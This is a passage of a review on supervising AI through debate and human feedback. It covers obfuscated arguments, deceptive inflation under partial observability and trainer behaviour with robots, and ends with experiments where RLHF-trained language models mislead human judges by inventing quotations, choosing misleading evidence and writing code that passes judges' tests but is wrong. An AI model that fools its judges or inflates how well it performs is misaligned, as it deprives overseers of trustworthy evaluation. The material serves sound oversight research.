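Assistants can also compete. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models argue before a weaker judge. Each model answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

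The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues show how this could work with the question of how many primes there are below 16. The correct answer is six, but the first debater, Alice, says seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

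| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count for each half | True count for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her total, so a false total always leads her to another false claim. She ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks four sums and one number, notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. For primes below about a billion, the debate would last 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had given the right total and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

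Irving and colleagues prove a general theorem about debates in which a polynomial-time algorithm is the judge. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in P. If one model proposes solutions for it to check, it can handle NP. If two models debate for a polynomial number of steps, it can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem. The theorem says that for any question *q* in this class, one can choose a judge *H* so that the answer is yes exactly when

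$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Alice has an opening statement *x*<sub>0</sub> such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*<sub>1</sub>), she can answer with *x*<sub>2</sub>, and so on until the judge agrees with her. A full account of why she is right would cover all of Bob's possible replies. The judge sees only one line of argument, but that is enough to settle the question if both sides play perfectly.

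The judge may not have to read all of that line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any question debate can decide, the number of items the judge must look up in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly constant number of look-ups. In theory, then, debate helps a supervisor who can't keep up with the amount of work to be judged, as well as one who is less capable than the agent.

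These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge always judges the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues worry that a human judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a true premise that both debaters accept. They also doubt that people can always follow a dispute about concepts they don't understand, or combine many pieces of uncertain evidence correctly.

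"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program. It recognised 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, and few disputes between people can be settled by a fact that certain.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the supervisor can be much less capable than the learner, but the learner's opponent in the debate cannot, because a much stronger learner may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Debate therefore still needs a competent critic, but another model takes that role, and the supervisor judges a much simpler dispute.

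### Flaws in arguments too large to search

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives an example using the number RSA-2048. Tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater still claims that it has none, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, so the dishonest debater's final claim is true.

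Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this one would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But in trials with human debaters and judges, they found that people could construct similar arguments about physics questions.

To do this, the dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is below 0.1%. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows which one.

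An honest expert's argument can look to the judge much like one with a flaw that nobody has found. It may also be long, with many steps that all have to hold, and the expert may be unable to prove that someone would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive several flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use random choices. Debate then loses most of its advantage over having one model propose answers.

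*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because the argument can be far too long to produce in that form, even when a version that an AI could judge is short.

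### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep debates short. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, and a human judges the last one. If Alice named the right direction, she earns reward in proportion to Bob's error.

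Suppose Alice makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that they are not all true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, and her overall claim still fails. Bob can win because he knows there is a flaw somewhere, even though he can't find it.

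Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computing power comparable to hers. But the bound on his work grows steeply with the number of claims per round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with 100 steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. When Alice can't find a stable way to argue, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is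 true, because it can't distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind.

This is a safe way to fail, but it would make the method less useful in fields where one sign error can ruin a result. The protocol's own theory had a similar problem in an earlier preprint, where the definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed it. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Experiments would have to test whether training would produce him, and so far most trials of debate have used language models as both debaters and judges.

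Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, depending on which true claims it makes, how it frames them and how it orders them. For example, a model that correctly argues that a drug works could cite only trials run by one manufacturer and leave the judge with too good an impression of that company. Small slants in each round can add up over a long debate, and training that rewards only the verdict does nothing to discourage them. Holland and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine what the whole debate conveys.

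### Judging without seeing the result

All these methods assume that the judge can eventually see the facts that decide the question. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF when people see only part of what happened and have to guess the rest.

Suppose a learner succeeds at a task 60% of the time. A rater who sees each result gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, so the average rating is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A rater who sees no results but assumes an 80% chance of success gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training on these ratings would favour a learner that shows no results, although it succeeds no more often. A learner that showed only its successes would average 0.84, because it would earn 1 for the 60% of attempts that succeed and 0.6 for the others.

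| What the learner shows | Rating if the rater assumes 80% success when shown nothing | Rating if the rater knows what a missing result means |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No results | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Successes only | 0.84 | 0.2 |

The last column describes a rater who knows how often each kind of learner fails when it shows nothing, so hiding results brings no advantage. But the rater has to know the learner's habits, which change during training, and can only learn them by checking some of the hidden results.

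Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a learner makes its performance look better than it is, and overjustification when it gives something up to make a good impression. If the learner in the example succeeded 90% of the time, it would earn 0.8 by showing its results and 0.6 by hiding them. It would therefore gain by documenting every success at length, even if the user didn't need the documents and had to wait for them. Lang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions RLHF always produces at least one of these behaviours.

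If the training algorithm takes account of what the person giving feedback could and couldn't see, it can sometimes recover what that person wants from the feedback. In other realistic cases it can't, because different goals would lead to exactly the same feedback.

### Cases a judge cannot tell apart

A simple lemma in Mahran (2026), *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives the general limit. Mahran sorts all possible cases into groups that look identical to a given judge. Because the verdict depends only on what the judge perceives, it must be the same for every case in a group. If *P*(*s*) is what the judge perceives in case *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the verdict, then

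$$P(s) = P(s') \;\Rightarrow\; V(s) = V(s')$$

More effort or better incentives will not change this unless they change what the judge perceives, as a second camera angle would have done for the people watching the robot hand. The lemma is not about the judge's general ability, so it does not support the competence requirement as it stands.

Several judges together can distinguish two cases if at least one of them can. For example, a mathematical manuscript's proofs may be valid or invalid and its ideas original or borrowed, which makes four kinds of manuscript. Lean separates valid proofs from invalid ones but can't detect borrowed ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used existing ideas without properly citing them. An expert on the literature might detect such borrowing but miss an invalid step. Together, Lean and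 the expert could separate all four kinds. Mahran proves that an additional judge helps only by distinguishing cases that the others confuse, so a second copy of Lean would add nothing.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. Lean would approve a valid proof with borrowed ideas, and the expert would approve an invalid proof with original ones. A learner rewarded for the number of approvals would get the same reward for both proofs, even though the separate verdicts distinguish them.

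## Experiments with people training simple agents and robots

Researchers have studied people training agents since about 2000, mostly using game characters and small robots on tasks the trainer could easily do. Almost anyone can see whether a robot has reached a ball, so these supervisors rarely lacked competence. Training still went wrong because they gave feedback late, stopped giving it, or meant something by it that the algorithm could not represent.

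### An agent in a chatroom

One of the earliest trials took place in LambdaMOO, an online community whose members chatted by text in shared virtual rooms. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that joined the conversation. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a local game in which everyone who shares a sentiment says so. Any user could reward or punish the agent with a command. The agent also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild blame.

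Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. This feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments, while one, "User M", gave 594. The researchers had expected a few people to dominate, so Cobot learned separate preferences for each user and combined those of whoever was in the room. It learned almost nothing for most users, but for User M it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time, which matched the rewards M had given.

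Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues think some users got bored with it, since people on LambdaMOO valued novelty. But even users with stable preferences, including User M, gave less feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it. An algorithm that treats silence as neutral can't distinguish a satisfied supervisor from one who has lost interest or left the room.

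### Guidance sent as reward

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. The teachers could communicate only by using the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could link to an object by clicking on it. All but one taught Sophie the task.

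The logs show that players also used the reward to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so they were probably telling her to pick it up. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on and credited the reward to Sophie's last action. Many players noticed that rewarding objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

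On average, 69.8% of players' rewards were positive, and most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that players gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it. The algorithm treats a reward meant as encouragement as a sign that the behaviour was good, even if it was not.

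Unlike Cobot's users, these players gave more feedback as training went on. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many gave about one per action. Sophie's progress seems to have encouraged them. They also had a game to finish and a payment of $5 to $10 that depended on the result, whereas Cobot's users had neither. So human feedback does not always decline over time the way it did with Cobot.

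In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot so that people could guide its next action as well as reward its last one. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The players already knew what Sophie should do, so this is a fairly clear case of a competent supervisor teaching better when given more ways to communicate.

### Agents that exploit praise

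Treating human feedback as a reward to maximize can also go badly wrong. Suppose someone is teaching a dog to walk five steps along a path to a door. They give it 1 point for each step along the path, take away 1 point when it steps onto the grass, and give it 2 points for coming back. Each response is sensible, but a dog that keeps stepping off the path and back on earns 1 point per round trip. After six trips, it has earned more than the 5 points it would get for walking to the door, so a dog that only wants points will keep doing this and never arrive.

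Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to find out what people expect a learner to do with their feedback. A model that treats feedback as a comment on an action fitted the responses better than one in which the learner collects as much reward as it can. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* cites their work as evidence that algorithms that treat feedback as reward to be maximized often fall into "positive reward cycles". In these cycles, the learner repeats behavior nobody wanted, even though the trainer understands the task.

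Knox and Stone avoided this problem in 2009 with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give each action, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future rewards, so it won't choose an action it expects to be criticized now in order to earn praise later.

Another method, Advise, allows for a trainer who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, it assumes that each verdict is correct with probability *C* and counts how many more times the trainer has called an action right than wrong. If that difference is Δ, the probability that the action is right is

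$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If each of the trainer's verdicts has an 80% chance of being correct (*C* = 0.8), an action with three more favourable than unfavourable verdicts has about a 98% chance of being the right one. This method can handle random mistakes by the trainer, but like TAMER, it assumes that the trainer's opinion of an action stays the same while the learner improves.

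### Feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour

The 2017 experiment with a virtual dog tested that assumption. Online workers had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the green squares, took a detour around them or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the workers' ratings of the detour's first step.

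| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the detour as an improvement when it followed bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Their ratings after alright and good behaviour did not differ significantly.

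This might look like inconsistency, but it can be good teaching. A trainer can reward a mediocre action while it is progress and punish it once the learner can do better. Reinforcement learning already has a measure that behaves this way, the advantage function:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is what it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 when the learner nearly always picks the worst action, but about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. The best action then has an advantage of about 0.

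On this view, a supervisor should give almost no feedback once the learner has mastered the task, and User M gave almost none. But fatigue would also reduce feedback, so we can't tell from the decline alone which was responsible. The dog experiment is better evidence because the feedback changed from positive to negative, which fatigue would not explain.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Its developers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the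 whole sequence.

TAMER learned the simpler behaviours on the same robot but tended to forget them when it learned new ones. In one test, the trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still. When it later stayed still again, it received a single reward and then drove off. That reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so it lowered its estimate until the estimate for driving forward was higher. The trainer was a member of the research team who knew how to exploit COACH's strengths, so other people might well need more than two minutes to train the robot. But the comparison shows that good feedback can have the opposite of its intended effect if the algorithm interprets it wrongly.

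### Reaction time, attention and fatigue

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time the feedback arrived. COACH assigned the feedback to the decision six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before it. This works well enough for approaching a ball, where neighbouring decisions are similar. It works less well when one bad decision falls among several good ones, because COACH penalises them all.

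Trainers may also have to do another task while giving feedback. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, had 13 people train a simulated robot to copy its right arm's movements with its left arm. Participants wore a band that picked up muscle signals from their forearm, and flexed their wrist to help control the robot. They pressed keys with the other hand to reward or punish it.

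Several participants found it hard to concentrate on controlling the robot and giving feedback at the same time. Participants tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the difference in the total was not significant. Feedback dropped noticeably when the arm started to move, because participants were busy adjusting their wrists. The robot therefore got the least guidance when its task changed. Some participants gave more than 400 signals, out of 10,400 decisions in about five minutes. The robot also received an automatic reward for accuracy and learned about equally well in every condition, so the study is better evidence of how trainers behave than of how much their feedback helps.

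A lapse matters much more if the supervisor has to prevent every disaster. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, it prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. The catastrophe in Road Runner was more complex. The classifier made it rarer, but the agent still caused some because it found situations that the classifier misjudged.

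Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would take an infeasible amount of human labour in more challenging environments. One reason is that when catastrophes are rare, the person has to watch until enough of them have occurred. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples and the person spends one second on each moment of play. If one moment in 20 is dangerous, collecting the examples takes about 5.6 hours. If only one in 10,000 is, it takes about 2,800 hours, or almost 70 working weeks, and the person has to stay alert throughout.

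### Comparing clips after the fact

The comparison method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 removes most of these time pressures, because people judge recorded clips. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Making the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours.

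The people making the comparisons had some of the same habits as the dog trainers. In the racing game Enduro, players earn points by overtaking, which random driving rarely achieves. People preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, and agents trained on these preferences played better than agents trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, a puzzle game, agents trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were confusing to judge. Longer clips might have helped, but they would have taken longer to watch.

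In Pong, when the researchers trained the reward model only on judgements of early behaviour, with no fresh ones later, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never scored any, so it played the same rally over and over.

The clearest case in this research of people approving of poor performance is the robot hand that learned to move between the camera and the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

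### Pushes and takeovers

A hand on a robot arm can convey much more than a button. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat it as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The robot scores possible paths by a weighted sum of features, such as how high it carries a cup and how close it comes to a laptop. When someone pushes the arm, it works out how the rest of the path would look if bent in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

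$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})]$$

Φ stands for the features of a path, and α controls how much the robot learns from one push. If the push lowers the cup from 40 cm to 25 cm above the table, the weight on height falls, and the robot chooses lower paths for the rest of this task and for later ones. In one study, ten participants spent less time and effort correcting a robot that learned this way than one that went back to its plan.

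The extra information is not always intended. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup, and the robot could learn that tilting is fine. In a 2018 follow-up, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot change only one weight per push, deliberately discarding part of the signal to reduce this unintended learning.

A supervisor can also take over the controls, an approach that builds on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In DAgger, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the robot acts, a person supplies the correct action for the situations it gets into, and the robot retrains on these examples together with the earlier ones. In a takeover, the supervisor instead waits until the robot is going wrong, steers it out of trouble and hands back control. If the system records ten actions a second, a five-second takeover provides 50 examples of what to do in a situation the robot handles badly.

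The best-known recent system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot starts with a small set of demonstrations and then practises on real hardware. An image classifier detects whether it has succeeded, and an operator takes over when it gets stuck. The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board, assembling furniture and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the robots succeeded twice as often as those trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

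The takeovers don't explain all of this, since the robots trained by imitation learned from people too. The success signal lets the robot find actions that work better than the operator's. The corrections keep it from spending hours on hopeless attempts, and the operator needs to correct it less often as it improves.

The company Physical Intelligence (2025) has since applied the same combination to a larger model, π\*0.6, which controls robots. It trained the model on demonstrations, the model's own practice and takeovers by expert operators. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. By the company's own measurements, the training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

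### Ratings, directions and demonstrations

Relative feedback, such as "more to the left", falls between a bare rating and a full correction. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on simulated billiards and a task where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. Each kind of feedback trained a model that then guided the learner's exploration. A program supplied the feedback because people could not have provided enough for so many runs.

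| | Relative feedback | Good-or-bad ratings | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500–1,000 labels | about 5 times as many | about as many, with similar or slightly worse results |
| Robot navigation | 350–500 labels | almost 10 times as many | 50–100 |

The amount of information per label may explain much of the difference in billiards. A shot counted as good only if it was within 5° of the correct direction. If the rated shots pointed in all directions equally, fewer than 3% would have been good, so a rating would have carried about 0.18 bits. "Left" or "right" carries nearly 1 bit, five to six times as much. In navigation, where anything within 20° counted as good, the same calculation gives only a twofold advantage, far less than the difference in the number of labels. A direction also gives the learner a way to improve its action, whereas after "bad" it has to search for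 one.

Demonstrations did best in navigation because walking roughly towards the goal works well there, and a few examples are enough to show this. But a person must be able to operate the robot to give demonstrations, while relative feedback only requires recognising whether the robot should turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or carry on. In a final test with human feedback, the researchers collected 500 such labels in under 40 minutes, and the robot trained with them crossed a real obstacle course with only minor scrapes.

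Relative feedback worked less well when the robot had to change its behaviour a lot. Schiavi and colleagues moved the trained robot to a building with narrow corridors and doorways, where it reached the goal 68% of the time. After they used feedback to adapt it and allowed turns of any size, it succeeded only 61% of the time, and its collision rate rose from 4% to 21%. When the program that supplied the feedback corrected the robot directly, success rose to 93%. The program could therefore guide the robot well, but the model trained on its labels had not learned enough to replace it.

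A supervisor can also save detailed feedback for where it is most useful. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a scheme in which the person first checks whether the learner has chosen the right goal. If it hasn't, the person names the right one, and corrects individual actions only when the goal is right. A version that left the individual actions to reinforcement learning needed much less data than ordinary imitation on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game for learning agents.

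### Learners that outperformed their trainers

In nearly all of these experiments, the supervisor was more capable than the learner. The exception usually cited is Deep TAMER, a 2018 version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network. After 15 minutes of human feedback, it played the Atari game Bowling better than the people who had trained it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* takes this as confirmation that the trainers' skill does not limit the learner's performance. The backflips also suggest this, since few people could have produced them by controlling the robot's joints.

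These cases count against the competence requirement as stated, but the judging was easy, since anyone can see how many pins have fallen or whether a robot has landed on its foot. No experiment included a learner whose good and bad work looked equally good to people who could see all of it. Most of the learners also had only a few possible actions and trained for minutes or hours, so they had little opportunity to find behaviour that fooled the supervisor, although the robot hand did find some.

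Zhang and colleagues point out that a Go program trained entirely by playing against itself beat one that had first imitated human experts. The self-trained program needed no human judgement because the rules of Go determine who wins. Human feedback matters most on tasks without such rules, where it is also much harder to establish that a learner has surpassed its trainer.

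## Experiments with people judging language models unaided

A wrong answer from a language model can look just like a right one, whereas a robot's failure is usually easy to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's output before and after RLHF to test whether the training had improved the output or only made it look better.

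### Judging the same model before and after RLHF

In the reading task, the model received a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used a different model for each task, both with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

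Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated the judges. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

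People then judged the results. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, the judges saw output from before and after training and didn't know which was which.

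| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as right, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first column and 18.3 in the last. The judges also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

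If correctness had stayed exactly the same, we could also calculate from the first two rows which kinds of mistake became more common. Let *a* be the increase in wrong outputs approved and *r* the increase in right outputs rejected, both as shares of all outputs. Approval then rises by *a* − *r* and the error rate by *a* + *r*. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the additional errors were bad programs that judges approved. In the first column, *a* is 10.8 and *r* is 4.8, so judges also rejected more right answers. A model that had only become more convincing would not cause that, so some of its new arguments may have confused people.

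Even before the training, the judges' error rate was over 40%, and guessing between the two answers would have given 50%. They had three minutes, which at an ordinary reading speed is enough for about 700 words, or a fifth of the story. People without a time limit had agreed on the right answers when the dataset was built, so the judges lacked time rather than ability. The time limit was the same after the training, so the error rate rose because the judges were misled, not because they had less time.

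Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The increase wasn't due to a few gullible judges, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained. The judges also hadn't stopped trying, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model's output did improve, and people mistook its wrong outputs for correct ones far less often.

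### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some relied on irrelevant evidence, and others switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and had subtler flaws. The model also picked out misleading passages from the story or made up evidence. When asked about open-access journals, it invented a quotation with figures for how much they would add to the British economy. One judge gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing with its answer.

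Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the judge's three to five tests, even though the training had never used those tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests instead of following the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

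No one had instructed the model to deceive. A program earned the same reward for passing two easy tests whether or not it solved the problem, so training reinforced anything that passed them. Because the behaviour arose this way, it may also be hard to detect from the model's internal activity. One detector that uses such activity had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried the detector on their own model, it did little better than guessing.

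### What the reward model could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in this experiment's code, found during an attempt to build on it. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The learner received only about the first tenth of the story. Chandna and colleagues checked this excerpt with GPT-4o, which judged it insufficient to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The learner could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

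Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave both the learner and the reward model the full story, and let the learner reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose too. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this last result as the learner exploiting the reward, because accuracy did not fall. But Wen and colleagues' original finding was also that reward rose while accuracy stayed flat.

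The critics changed only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human judging. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off. The learner's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. Still, the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer account of the same work, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

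Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The critics object that the original paper never mentions this choice, and that competent developers would try to avoid it.

The reply reasonably describes some raters, but it changes what the experiment shows. The reading results show what happens when the supervisor can't see the facts that decide the question, which Lang and colleagues had analysed mathematically. The results don't show that RLHF misleads people when the reward model has those facts, and the repaired version suggests it doesn't have to. The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on their users'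 feedback.

The programming result is stronger evidence because the judges had the complete program and could run it. But the reward was crude, since it was based on two easy tests and a developer with 34 tests would normally use more. Nobody varied the judges' skill or gave them an hour instead of ten minutes. A more capable model would solve more of these problems, so it could often earn approval by being right, but it would have the same incentive as the small model on problems beyond its ability.

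### Confident answers

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the learner found weaknesses in its judges by trial and error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for such a weakness directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, testing whether people miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. They told language models to sound unsure or authoritative while summarising news, describing products or explaining how to do things. Raters who couldn't see these instructions marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers more carefully themselves.

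| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

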